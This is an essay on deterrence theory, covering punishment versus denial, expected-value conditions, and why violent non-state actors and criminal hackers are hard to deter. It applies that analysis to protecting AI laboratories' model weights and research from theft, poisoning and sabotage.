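# Deterring violent non-state actors, the effect of anonymity, and the protection of AI laboratories from cyberattack

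## What a threat of retaliation needs in order to deter

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an unwanted action, such as an armed attack, usually by threatening consequences. Strategists developed most of its theory between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Both governments had nuclear weapons, and each had territory, leaders and cities that the other could hit. After the Cold War, and especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001, scholars tried to extend the theory to violent non-state actors, meaning groups and individuals who use violence for their own ends and are not part of a government. Criminal hacker gangs are not violent in this sense, but they raise many of the same problems because they too can hide and may own little that an army could strike. Companies that develop advanced AI have reason to worry about both such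 attackers and foreign governments.

### Punishment and denial

In a 1959 monograph, Glenn Snyder, one of the first post-war theorists of deterrence, distinguished two ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by punishment, also called deterrence by retaliation, means threatening to harm the attacker afterwards. Deterrence by denial means convincing the attacker that the attack will fail or gain too little. In Cold War Europe, the threat to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear strikes was punishment, while enough troops and tanks to halt the invasion would have been denial. Freedman (2021) points out in *The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* that both follow from a single definition. If deterring an adversary means persuading it that it will lose more than it gains by acting, a defender can increase the expected losses or reduce the expected gains. The association with nuclear weapons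 led people to think of the losses first.

Deterrence by denial looks much like ordinary defence. Snyder distinguished deterrence from defence by saying that deterrence works on the enemy's intentions and defence on the enemy's capability (quoted by Yamashita in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*). A strong lock is defence when it stops a burglar at the door, and deterrence by denial when the burglar sees it and walks on. A defence therefore can't deter attackers who don't know about it.

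Snyder conceded that the line between punishment and denial is not absolutely sharp. The American troops in Western Europe were too few to deny the Soviet Union a successful full-scale invasion, but they made nuclear punishment more likely, because Soviet forces could not have attacked without killing Americans.

Most of the classic studies rate denial as more reliable than punishment, according to Mazarr (2021) in *Understanding Deterrence*. An attacker can see forces in its path, but punishment comes later, and the attacker may convince itself that the defender will lose its nerve because punishing is risky for the defender too. Yamashita, following Snyder, writes that punishment threatens great damage with a generally low probability, while denial threatens less damage with a high probability. The damage from punishment is also harder for the attacker to estimate in advance.

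### The basic condition

The reasoning behind both kinds of threat is a comparison of expected values, that is, of outcomes weighted by how likely they are. In the version that Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, sets out, the adversary compares what it can expect from defying a demand with what it can expect from complying, and the threat works if defiance comes out worse. Stripped to its simplest form, a threat deters an attack when

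chance of success × gain < chance of being identified and punished × cost of the punishment

or, in symbols,

*s* × *G* < *q* × *C*

Denial makes the left side smaller, by lowering either the chance of success *s* or the gain *G*. Punishment makes the right side larger.

Suppose a state is considering an attack that has a 50% chance of success and would gain it 10 units if it succeeded. The expected gain is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If there is a 30% chance that the victim would retaliate and inflict a loss of 50, the expected punishment is 0.3 × 50 = 15. This is more than the expected gain, so the state holds back. Now suppose a small armed group has the same opportunity but only 10 units to lose. The victim is just as likely to retaliate, but it cannot take more than the group has, so the expected punishment is 0.3 × 10 = 3. This is less than the expected gain of 5, so the group attacks.

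With the same numbers, any chance of punishment above 10% is enough to deter the state (0.1 × 50 = 5), but the defender needs a chance above 50% to deter the group. Threatening heavier retaliation does not help, because the group can lose at most 10. But if better defenses cut the attack's chance of success from 50% to below 30%, the attack is worth less than 3 to the group, and the existing weak threat of punishment is enough. The figure of 10 is an assumption, and much of the disagreement about deterring such groups is about how much they have to lose.

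Yamashita gives another version of the condition, credited to the political scientist Alexander George, in which the attacker collects its gain only if no retaliation comes. If *C* combines the attacker's costs and expected damage, the condition becomes *q* × *C* > (1 − *q*) × *G*. This version suits an invasion, where the response may well undo the conquest, better than it suits theft, since a thief can be caught after passing on the goods, or can fail and never be caught. Keeping the chance of success separate from the chance of retaliation allows for both cases.

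The simple form also omits the money and effort the attacker spends on preparing and carrying out the attack, which a good defence increases. More seriously, it sets the value of doing nothing at zero. Schaub notes that scholars have not thought through the benefits of restraint, and for some attackers restraint is itself a disaster. If the state in the example expected to lose 12 by staying quiet, it would attack, because attacking has an expected value of 5 − 15 = −10, which is a smaller loss. Mazarr gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders believed that the country faced ruin unless it acted. Mazarr argues that the attacker's motivation is the first thing to examine in any deterrence problem, and that some form of reassurance is almost always part of a successful strategy.

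Deterrence depends on the attacker's estimates of all these quantities. If the state in the example believes the chance of punishment is 5% when it is really 30%, it expects a loss of 2.5 and attacks. Deterrence has then failed, even if the defender punishes the state as promised.

### What each term requires

For *q* to be much above zero, the defender must be able to work out who attacked. This hardly came up in the classic theory, because there would have been no doubt about who sent a Soviet army across the German border. Freedman raises it when discussing the "grey area" between peace and open fighting, where governments use proxies, information campaigns and cyber-operations. Denial still works there, since a defender can protect a system without knowing who will attack it. Punishment is harder, because the defender must identify the culprit accurately and find a suitable sanction.

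For *C* to be large, the attacker must value something that the defender can reach. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that the power to hurt works only on a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose, and that using it requires knowing what the adversary values. For example, a driver at a crossroads can bluff another driver by threatening a collision, but this bluff is useless against an unmanned vehicle.

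Different types of adversary value different things. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) lists the usual concerns of states as territory, political and economic stability, military strength and spheres of influence. Violent non-state actors care about popularity, legitimacy, prestige, the cohesion of the group, its leaders and a safe haven. An air force can threaten most of what states value, and it can also threaten a group's leaders and safe haven, but bombing is unlikely to make the group less popular with the people who live where the bombs fall.

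The threat must also be credible, so *q* depends both on whether the defender can identify the attacker and on whether it would then act. A 30% chance of punishment might combine a 60% chance of identification with a 50% chance that the defender then acts. Mazarr divides credibility into capability and will, both as the attacker sees them. Will is less fixed than capability. It depends heavily on whether the attack touches a vital interest of the defender, and attackers exploit this by keeping each provocation small. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compares the tactic to a child who has been told not to go in the water and who starts by dangling bare feet in it. A commitment does not apply below some threshold, and the threshold is usually unclear. A government cannot make up for this with a general reputation for toughness, because in the research that Mazarr reviews, leaders mostly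 consider whether a defender would respond in the case at hand.

Finally, a deterrent threat needs an implied promise to leave the other side alone if it refrains, which the simple formula does not show. Schelling observes that "One more step and I shoot" is a deterrent threat only if the listener also understands that he will not be shot if he stops. If he expects to be shot either way, he has no reason to stop and may have a reason to shoot first. Only punishment that depends on the attack therefore counts towards *C*. A group that expects the government to hunt it down whatever it does, or to blame it for attacks by others, loses little extra by attacking. This makes deterrence harder for governments that have declared that they aim to destroy the group.

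The promise is harder still to make believable when the defender demands that the other side stop something it is already doing. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats of that kind. A defender trying to deter can say what it will punish and then wait, but one trying to compel has to set a deadline, say how much the other side must give up, and convince it that compliance will not bring another demand. Many armed groups are already fighting when a government first threatens them, so what officials call deterrence is often compellence, or a mixture of the two.

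### From territorial movements to lone attackers

Non-state attackers differ widely in how well they meet these requirements. *Deterrence and Coercion of Non-State Actors*, a 2008 National Institute for Public Policy study led by Keith Payne, compared ten conflicts between states and such groups over about two hundred years. It sorted the groups by features that bear on a threat of retaliation: central or scattered leadership, location inside or outside the opposing state, and dependence on other governments. Four of the ten operated on the territory of the state they were fighting, and four had at least one foreign patron or ally.

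Movements that hold territory are the most like states. The Barbary regencies of North Africa, whose ships preyed on American merchants around 1800, had central leadership and a fixed location. Hizballah operates from Lebanon and over time has placed representatives in the Lebanese government. Such movements have people and property in a known place that they do not want to lose.

Clandestine networks give up a known location in order to be safer. The Red Army Faction, which hoped to start a revolution in West Germany in the 1970s and 1980s, hid inside the state it was attacking. The state's police and laws apply to a group on its own soil, which makes denial easier and punitive threats more believable, but the government also has to worry about injuring innocent citizens. A network with many independent cells is harder still to deter, because there may be no single leader who could be persuaded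 to call off the attacks.

A proxy is a non-state group that acts with a government's help or tolerance. The group itself may be as elusive as any other network, but its patron has a capital and an economy that a defender can threaten instead. That threat depends on the patron restraining the group, and the patron may not fully control it and may be dangerous to provoke. Payne's team describes how fear of a wider war with Iran and Syria complicated Israel's options against Hizballah, which both governments supported. Hizballah also shows that a single organisation can both hold territory and be a proxy.

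Criminal gangs are after money. They usually have no population to govern, no cause to discredit and few targets for a military strike, but their members have savings to lose and want to stay out of prison. Societies have long relied on punishment to deter such people. Schelling remarks that we deal with criminals mostly by hurting them afterwards, or threatening to, rather than by surrounding ourselves with walls and armed guards. When jail is meant as a threat, the fewer people who have to go there, the better it has worked. This threat depends on police who can find the offender and a court with power over him, and a hacker working from abroad may be beyond the reach of both.

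The lone attacker is at the far end of the scale, with no organisation to break up and no patron to pressure. A defender can threaten their life, liberty and possessions. For someone who has already decided to give these up, *C* is close to zero, and the size of the threatened penalty makes no difference.

### What an AI laboratory holds

An AI laboratory's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which are stored as computer files. Developers produce them through long and expensive training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating that work. Laboratories also hold the code for training and operating models, the training data, and unpublished research. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that advanced AI systems are becoming more valuable targets for theft and for data poisoning, which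 means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. They drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, whose top-ranked priority was a national strategy to deter nation-states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

AI companies have stopped giving the public access to their best models because these are so capable of cyberattack, according to *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank. Outsiders cannot subscribe to these models, which raises *G* for a thief.

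A laboratory still has its files after a thief copies them, so it may not notice the theft, and punishing the thief does not retrieve the copy. An attacker may instead want to wreck the laboratory's work by deleting files, corrupting a model or damaging the machines it runs on. Such an attacker needs no buyer for a stolen model and no computers to run it, because the damage is what the attacker wants.

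## The case that non-state groups cannot be reliably deterred by retaliation

The National Security Strategy that President George W. Bush issued in September 2002 stated that "[t]raditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". Its chapter *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us* argued that such an enemy's soldiers wanted to die as martyrs and that having no state was the enemy's best protection. Academics and policymakers were quick to dismiss deterrence after the September 11 attacks, according to Fisher's *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* (2007). The former intelligence officer Shmuel Bar writes in *Deterring Terrorists* (2008) that the same belief had long been conventional wisdom in Israel, and that it led to a strategy of disrupting and eradicating terrorist groups instead. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (2002), published by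 the American research organisation RAND, Davis and Jenkins called the concept of deterrence "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism, although they thought governments could still influence parts of a terrorist network.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies similar reasoning to advanced AI. It argues that powerful states can deter one another from reckless AI projects but cannot count on deterring terrorists, so states should therefore keep dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands.

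Few of these writers think that terrorists are irrational. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), who believe that states can deter many such groups, write in *Deterring Terrorism* that this charge is more common in the popular press than in scholarship. Davis and Jenkins write that "Terrorists are not irrational", but add that some live in a closed world and tolerate sharp conflicts between their beliefs and the facts. Elbahy (2019), in *Deterring violent non-state actors*, finds the literature divided on the question.

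The stronger version of the argument accepts that a group weighs gains against losses. A threat deters the group when *s* × *G* < *q* × *C*, where *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *G* is the gain from success, *q* is the chance of punishment, and *C* is the harm the punishment would do to the group. But several features of non-state groups make *C* small, make *G* large, or make punishment depend little on whether the group attacks.

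### Little to hit

Retaliation can deter an attacker only if it threatens something the attacker values. An enemy can damage a state's security, its people's welfare and its ability to make decisions by striking its capital, leaders or army. Elbahy argues that non-state groups have few such targets, and that a defender often can't locate the ones they have or tell which they value. Such a group can threaten a government's control of its territory, but the government cannot make an equivalent threat in return. Terrorists "lack a return address", as the political scientist Richard Betts wrote.

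*Deterring Violent Non-State Actors in the New Millenium* (Casebeer and Thomas, 2002) compares a violent group to an organism with a life cycle. In its earliest stage, the group is an idea shared by a few people who have no recruits, training camps or steady income. Casebeer and Thomas think that threats aimed at a group's rational calculations work best later, once it has settled goals and a recognisable chain of authority. A small group with a sufficiently powerful weapon could do serious harm before it reaches that stage.

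Being hard to find also helps a group that is trying to wear a government down. *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), by Kydd and Walter, compares Hamas with al-Qaida. Israel had tracked down and killed Hamas's founder and his successor, but the United States had not yet found al-Qaida's leader, Osama bin Laden. (American forces killed him in 2011.) Kydd and Walter suspect that bin Laden expected to be a difficult target. American bombing of al-Qaida's camps had achieved nothing, and Afghanistan, where the group was based, had already defeated a Soviet army. He underestimated what the United States would do, and his Taliban hosts lost power within months of September 11. But deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of *q* and *C* before the attack, and bin Laden's estimate was apparently low.

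Governments also do not inflict every punishment they could. Kydd and Walter suggest that democracies are more constrained than authoritarian governments, which can round up suspects and their sympathisers with less concern for human rights. They cite Robert Pape, who studied 315 suicide attacks between 1980 and 2003 and found that the bombers targeted only democracies. Pape attributes this partly to the limits on how democracies retaliate.

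All this applies better to clandestine networks than to movements that govern territory, such as Hizballah.

### Members who accept death

Pape describes many terrorists as "willing to die", so a government has nothing to frighten them with. If a person sees dying in the attack as a reward, *C* may even be negative, and the attack becomes more attractive as death becomes more certain.

Devotion to a cause has a similar effect by raising *G*. The small armed group in the earlier example had 10 units to lose and stood to gain 10. Suppose its members were so devoted that they valued success at 1,000. Even if punishment were certain, they could lose only 10, so they would attack whenever the chance of success was above 1%. Deterrence by denial would also be difficult, because a defender would have to make the attack fail more than 99 times in 100. In setting out the case against their own position,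 Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that if motivation is high enough, a small chance of success outweighs a high chance of punishment.

A group may also have reasons to keep fighting that are unrelated to its stated goals. Davis and Jenkins observe that terrorism gives people status, power and psychological rewards, and that an organisation that exists to carry it out can hardly renounce it. They distinguish people driven by action or religious commitment, who change their demands so that the struggle can continue, from people with practical political aims, who stop once they no longer need violence. They place bin Laden in the first group and think governments usually have to eradicate, deflect or isolate such leaders. Many others in the wider al-Qaida network had practical aims, so the argument that devoted people can't be deterred doesn't apply to everyone whose help an attack requires.

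The argument also does not cover most criminals. Someone who steals an AI model to sell it wants to be alive and free to spend the money.

### Retaliation that helps the group

So far retaliation has been a cost, even if a small one. Some groups may want it. In a strategy of provocation, a weak group attacks in the hope that the government will respond brutally and drive ordinary people to the group's side. If *B* stands for what the group gains from being punished, the condition for deterrence becomes

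*s* × *G* < *q* × (*C* − *B*)

When *B* is larger than *C*, the right side is negative, so no threat of this kind can work. Making retaliation more certain then gives the group another reason to attack.

*Rational Extremism* (Lake, 2002) explains how extremists could benefit from retaliation. Extremists want things that most of their own society does not, and they lack the strength to get them. The moderates around them would rather negotiate, but do not know whether the opposing government would ever agree to an acceptable settlement. Massive retaliation looks to them like evidence that it would not. Some moderates also lose relatives or homes and want revenge. Both reactions bring the extremists supporters, money and fighters. *Do the Means Match the Ends* lists outside sponsors and shelter among sympathetic civilians as other possible rewards.

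Lake fits this into a simple bargaining model, in which two sides dispute something that they could divide, such as territory. Imagine a group so weak that it could expect to win only 5% of the territory by fighting today. The government would concede another 3% to avoid the costs of a fight, so the best deal the group could get is 8%. An attack costs the group the equivalent of 1%. Terrorism then pays if the backlash makes the group strong enough to expect more than 9% from a later fight. In general, it pays when

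expected share after the backlash > best deal available today + cost of the attack

Nineteen al-Qaida members died carrying out the September 11 attacks. Lake argues that because the group lost so little, its prospects did not have to improve much to make the attack worthwhile. He offers this as an informal extension of bargaining theory, without a full model of how each side would respond to the other, and he treats bin Laden's intentions as partly speculative. Bin Laden did boast in a 2004 video message that the Bush administration had been easy to provoke.

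Kydd and Walter point to domestic politics to explain why a government would do what its enemy wants. Infiltrating cells, sharing intelligence and arresting suspects do little harm to bystanders, but voters can't see most of this work. Kydd and Walter cite the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who argues that elected leaders may therefore choose more visible and less precise measures to prove that they are acting. They give the example of Spain, where for years the government responded to attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA by repressing the Basque community. This turned many Basques against the government, even some who did not condone the attacks.

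Provocation works only against governments capable of what Kydd and Walter call "middling levels of brutality". A government bound firmly by the rule of law will not overreact, and one prepared to commit genocide would destroy the people the group hopes to win over. The group also needs a community that might rally to it. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, expected a government crackdown to make ordinary Americans rise up, according to Lake, but no uprising came. A criminal gang has no such community, so *B* is close to zero.

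Even for political groups, the provocation theory had little evidence behind it for a long time. Carter (2013), in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerilla Attacks*, complained that researchers did not know whether groups used violence to provoke a forceful response or chose tactics that would avoid one. Kydd and Walter themselves accept that a large military response can make a country safer overall, despite radicalising some moderates, if it destroys the group's leadership or discourages other groups. The provocation argument is therefore stronger against indiscriminate retaliation than against punishing only the attackers, which requires knowing who and where they are. A later section covers the data on how often retaliation has caused a backlash.

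### Leaders who cannot call off an attack

A threat against a state usually goes to a government that can order its army not to attack. In a loose movement, the person who receives the threat may be unable to stop the attack. Davis and Jenkins note that terrorism involves many groups and often no central command, and a leader who recommends restraint may be accused of betrayal or killed. Elbahy mentions disputes within Al-Shabaab in Somalia and Boko Haram in Nigeria over whether to attack Western countries. After a threat, one faction might abandon such an attack while another went ahead.

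A leader's incomplete control over splinter groups weakens deterrence even if the leader fears punishment. Suppose that ordering an attack brings a 30% chance of retaliation. If the leader orders restraint, there is still a 20% chance that a splinter group attacks anyway and the government retaliates against the whole movement. Ordering the attack therefore adds only 10 percentage points to the risk. If the group has 10 units to lose, that is an added expected loss of 1 rather than 3. The government must be able to tell the factions apart to restore the full deterrent, and it often lacks the information to do so.

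Punishing leaders may further loosen their control over their followers. Klein's *Rethinking Terrorism as a Strategy of Provocation* describes an explanation by the political scientists Max Abrahms and Philip Potter for why groups attack civilians even when this makes governments less willing to concede. They suggest that where leadership is weak, rogue foot soldiers are free to choose their own tactics, and the result is indiscriminate violence. If they are right, killing a leader who had been restraining his followers could cause the kind of attack that the threat of retaliation was meant to prevent.

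Lone followers are even harder to deter, because a person who acts alone after reading a movement's propaganda has no orders for a leader to countermand. Threatening individual foot soldiers can also be of limited use. Trager and Zagorcheva note that deterring particular individuals weakens a group only if it is short of people willing to replace them.

### Destroying and deterring the same group

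A government that intends to destroy a group cannot easily promise to spare it if it refrains from attacking. Trager and Zagorcheva compare deterrence to a bargain, which is possible only if there is some outcome that both sides prefer to an all-out fight. Davis and Jenkins doubted that the United States could offer al-Qaida such a bargain. They wrote that the United States was trying to eradicate terrorist organisations and that the organisations knew this.

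If a group believes it has a 90% chance of being destroyed if it stays quiet and a 95% chance if it attacks, attacking adds only 5 percentage points to the risk. If the group has 10 units of value at stake, the expected loss from attacking is 0.5 units, and almost any prospect of success is worth more. The Israeli strategy that Bar describes suggests how this situation can sustain itself. Officials who think a group cannot be deterred try to eradicate it, which gives the group less to gain from restraint and so seems to confirm their view.

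Threats can also backfire when the group was not planning an attack. Elbahy gives the example of American warnings to al-Qaida against using nuclear weapons. Outsiders did not know whether al-Qaida intended to use them, and if it did not, it might have seen the warnings as aggression and become more hostile.

The security scholar Alex Wilner disputes the conclusion that a state can't both destroy and deter the same opponent. He points out that a terrorist campaign involves many kinds of people, and the state does not have to try to destroy all of them. He also draws on intra-war deterrence, which means deterring particular acts or the use of particular weapons during a war. In the Second World War, for example, Britain and Germany both had stocks of poison gas and feared retaliation in kind. Neither used gas against the other on the battlefield, although each was trying to defeat the other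 completely.

The reply works if the state has kept some punishment in reserve. Suppose a group at war with a government expects to lose 6 of its 10 units whatever it does, and the other 4 only if it uses a biological weapon. The government can threaten those 4 units to deter the weapon, but it has no punishment left to deter ordinary bombings. A group that already expects to lose everything has no such reason to hold back. Wilner's argument therefore allows that threats of retaliation can limit how an armed group fights, but it does little to show that they can stop the group from fighting.

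### Many attackers and one failure

Even if these arguments are too pessimistic and retaliation deters almost everyone, the number of possible attackers matters. Suppose that 1,000 groups or individuals are able to carry out a certain attack, and that over some period each has a 99.9% chance of being deterred. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one attacks is therefore about 63%. With *N* actors, each deterred with probability *r*, the formula is

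chance of at least one attack = 1 − *r*^*N*

| Chance that each actor is deterred | 10 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Nine states have nuclear weapons. If each were deterred with 99.9% reliability, the chance that at least one would attack would be about 0.9%. To get the same result with 1,000 actors, a defender would have to deter each with about 99.999% reliability. It is hard to see how anyone could achieve this by threats, or even measure it.

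In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. He worried that a future invention might make mass destruction easy enough for them to carry out. On this view, the 0.1% is the share of people whom no punishment would deter, rather than the chance that an ordinary person ignores the threat. If 1,000 people chosen at random gain the means to attack, the chance that at least one of them belongs to the residual is again 63%.

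The figures hold only if the actors decide independently. If all 1,000 responded to the same events in the same way, they might all attack or all hold back, and the chance of at least one attack would be nearer to 0.1%. That chance also matters much less when each attack does limited damage. A policy that reduced 1,000 burglaries to one, for example, would be a great success. The argument against relying on deterrence therefore applies only where a single successful attack would be intolerable, as with an engineered pandemic or the irreversible release of a dangerous AI model.

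Hendrycks and colleagues address cases of this kind when they propose that the major powers deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems to be a bid for global dominance. The powers are few, and their large data centres are easy to see and difficult to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues justify a different policy towards "rogue actors" mainly by saying that they are "less predictable". This category includes small pariah states as well as terrorist groups, so their distinction is not quite between states and non-state actors. They also say that deterrence can work only if dangerous AI stays with "rational actors", which brings them closer than Davis and Jenkins to claiming that terrorists are irrational.

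The number of potential attackers supports their position better than unpredictability, which alone is weak support because governments can be unpredictable too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI could help similar groups do far more damage. They also warn that a single person could cause a disaster by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards. As more people gain such abilities, *N* rises, even if no one becomes more willing to attack.

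They propose limiting what rogue actors can do by tracking AI chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into AI systems. They would secure the weights against well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees, but think full protection from the most capable states is implausible. They also argue that publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. A superpower that steals a model adds one actor to *N*, and that actor has cities and an economy to lose. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can use them, and nobody can take them back.

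## The case that such groups can be deterred by other means

Many scholars who think that states can deter armed groups concede that a government often can't find a group's members and that some of those members are willing to die. But they think the government can threaten other things or other people instead. Knopf (2010), in *Terrorism and the Fourth Wave in Deterrence Research*, reported a "surprising consensus" that deterrence could still play a part against terrorism, and a recognition that it would not always work.

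### Putting a group's cause at risk

People who would die for a cause care what happens to it. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that a powerful state can therefore put pressure on a group whose members it cannot find. It can send money and weapons to the government the group is fighting, press that government not to make concessions, help rival groups, or restrict fundraising abroad. If the state threatens to take these steps only in response to certain actions, the group has a reason to avoid those actions.

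The argument is mainly about deterring groups from cooperating with more dangerous ones. In 2005 the United States listed 42 foreign terrorist organisations, most of which cared mainly about local conflicts. Such a group might shelter or train foreign fighters in return for money and expertise, but it would probably give up those benefits to keep the United States out of its own war.

Suppose working with an international network would raise a separatist group's chance of winning self-rule by 2 percentage points. A powerful state has a 30% chance of discovering the arrangement, and would then help the local government enough to lower the group's chance by 10 points. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, which is more than the 2-point gain, so the group does better to refuse. This is true however devoted the members are, because the gain and the loss are both in their chance of winning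 self-rule. The state has to discover that the group is working with the network, but it does not have to find any of the members.

Trager and Zagorcheva sort groups by how motivated they are and by whether the state could accept some of their aims. They define motivation as how far a group values its political goals above other things, such as life, liberty and property. The table shows what a state can threaten in each case.

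| | State could accept some of the group's aims | Group's aims are the exact opposite of the state's |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker motivation | Life, liberty, property | Life, liberty, property |
| Stronger motivation | The group's political aims | Nothing that would deter it for long |

A group's place in the table depends on which state makes the threat. The Tamil Tigers and the government of Sri Lanka might have had nothing to bargain over, but the United States could still have offered to stay out of their war. For the United States, Trager and Zagorcheva put only parts of the al-Qaida network in the bottom right-hand corner. If a group of that sort stops attacking for a while, it may be preparing a larger attack.

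The approach requires the state to have something it can take away later. Releasing captured fighters is a poor concession because the state can't easily recapture them. Staying out of a local war is better because the state can still enter the war at any time. Either kind of concession may encourage other groups to demand the same.

Trager and Zagorcheva also suggest a way for a state to deter several groups when it can pursue only one. The state announces that it will concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous. Each group then wants to be slightly less violent than the others, and since none can be sure what the rest will do, all of them hold back. This might work with a handful of known organisations, but it would not help against a thousand individuals the state has never heard of.

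### Two groups in the southern Philippines

Trager and Zagorcheva test their argument on the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which was fighting for greater autonomy for Muslims in the southern Philippines. They class the MILF as strongly motivated because it kept fighting after the army overran its main base in July 2000. The Philippine government seemed willing to accept many of the group's aims, which mattered little to the United States. The MILF had let foreign militants use its camps, including members of Jemaah Islamiah, the Southeast Asian network behind the 2002 Bali bombing.

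After September 11, the United States threatened to add the MILF to its list of terrorist organisations, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. The American ambassador also warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links to Jemaah Islamiah. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help the authorities arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah. It later provided the army with intelligence and support for operations against other militants, including Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that was funded largely by kidnapping and had ties to bin Laden.

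The two governments had meanwhile tried force against Abu Sayyaf. In the first half of 2002, about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in an operation that killed several hundred of the group's members. Most of its leaders survived, two of its three hostages died, and the group moved to another island and went on bombing.

The MILF's behaviour is good evidence that a committed armed group will bargain over whom it works with, but weaker evidence that threats made the difference. The MILF had agreed to a ceasefire in November 2001 and was negotiating for political concessions, so it may have been responding to the rewards. The ambassador's warnings date from 2003, after the MILF had promised to help with arrests, and Trager and Zagorcheva presume that officials had made other threats in private. They also cite an October 2003 news report headlined "Jamaah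 Islamiyah Still Working with MILF". Abu Sayyaf is also not an ideal comparison, since it was much smaller and mostly wanted ransom money. Their evidence ends in 2005, before the MILF signed a comprehensive peace agreement with the government in 2014.

### Punishing people with more to lose

Wilner (2011), in *Deterring the Undeterrable*, looks for ways to put pressure on all parts of a terrorist organisation and on its supporters. He proposes punishment, denial and a newer approach, delegitimization, which challenges what terrorists believe.

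Punishment works best on people who are useful to an attack but don't intend to die in it. Financiers have assets that a government can freeze, and some are less committed than the fighters they fund. Smugglers and other criminal suppliers want a profit. Wilner suggests that people like A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad, may be the easiest to deter among those who could help terrorists get unconventional weapons. Even leaders who send others to die may want to live. During the Palestinian uprising of 2000–05, Israel circulated lists of wanted men, and some of the men turned themselves in to avoid being killed.

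A less severe threat can also be enough if it applies early. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to a supporter. When the planners first ask for money, the plan has a 10% chance of success, so contributing to it is worth 10. By the morning of the attack, the chance has risen to 80%, and the attack is worth 80. An expected punishment of 15 would therefore deter the supporter at the start but not on the morning of the attack. However, Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that the early stages are often the hardest to detect.

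They also point out that a government that wants to deter financiers should sometimes pursue one even when the case alone would not justify doing so, because other financiers are watching. The United States did not do this after Palestinian militants hijacked the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985. Italy released the leader of the group responsible, and the American government decided that preventing his release was not worth the diplomatic damage. After September 11, American investigators traced tens of millions of dollars that had gone to al-Qaida. This showed that a determined government can find financiers, but not that the risk of being found had deterred any of them.

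### Making attacks fail or achieve nothing

Wilner includes three things under denial. Defence lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, through guards and barriers or through random police checks that make planning harder. Mitigation limits the damage from a successful attack, for example through good emergency services and a public that recovers quickly. A state can also hinder the group's strategy by ensuring that even successful attacks bring the group no closer to its political goals. Defence reduces *s*, and the other two reduce *G*.

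A state can hinder a group's strategy with many of the measures that Trager and Zagorcheva recommend, such as aid to the government the group is fighting. They treat the aid as a punishment because the state sends it only if the group crosses a line. If the state sends the aid whatever the group does, it may still weaken the group, but it can no longer use the aid as a threat.

Wilner's example of defence comes from Israeli cities during the same uprising. Guards and checkpoints made buses, cafés and markets harder to reach, and suicide bombers increasingly blew themselves up at checkpoints or away from their targets. He thinks this made the tactic less useful and contributed to its decline.

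Other attackers have looked for ways around security measures. In an earlier paper, *Global Counterterrorism* (2008), Wilner describes how airport security adapted to the box cutters used on September 11 and then to a bomb hidden in a shoe. Plotters then tried liquid explosives in 2006. Al-Qaida kept returning to aircraft although they were among the best-protected civilian targets. In 2008, four attackers linked to the group assaulted the heavily guarded American consulate in Istanbul, and three of them died outside the entrance.

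Wilner's explanation is that a spectacular attempt attracts publicity even when it fails. If *F* is the value of a failed attack, the expected gain is not *s* × *G* but

*s* × *G* + (1 − *s*) × *F*

Suppose a successful attack is worth 10 to a group and a failed one is worth 4. Defences that cut the chance of success from 50% to 20% reduce the expected gain only from 7 to 5.2. If failure were worth nothing, the same defences would reduce it from 5 to 2. Denial should therefore work better against a burglar, who gets nothing from a safe that won't open, than against a group that wants attention.

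### Undermining the justification for violence

Deterrence by delegitimization tries to weaken the beliefs and community support a group relies on. Islamic law generally treats suicide as a sin, so al-Qaida needed religious rulings to justify suicide attacks. If respected scholars reject those rulings, recruits may hesitate and sympathisers may stop giving money. Wilner argues that the prospect of losing support can also restrain leaders.

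His main example is Sayyid Imam Sharif, also known as Dr Fadl, who had led Egypt's Islamic Jihad and helped develop al-Qaida's ideology. In 2007 Sharif published a series of articles that rejected, among other things, the killing of non-Muslims in Muslim countries. Al-Qaida's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote a treatise in reply, and by 2008 the group was spending about half its airtime defending its legitimacy. Al-Qaida evidently took the criticism seriously, but we can't tell from this whether anyone gave up an attack because of it.

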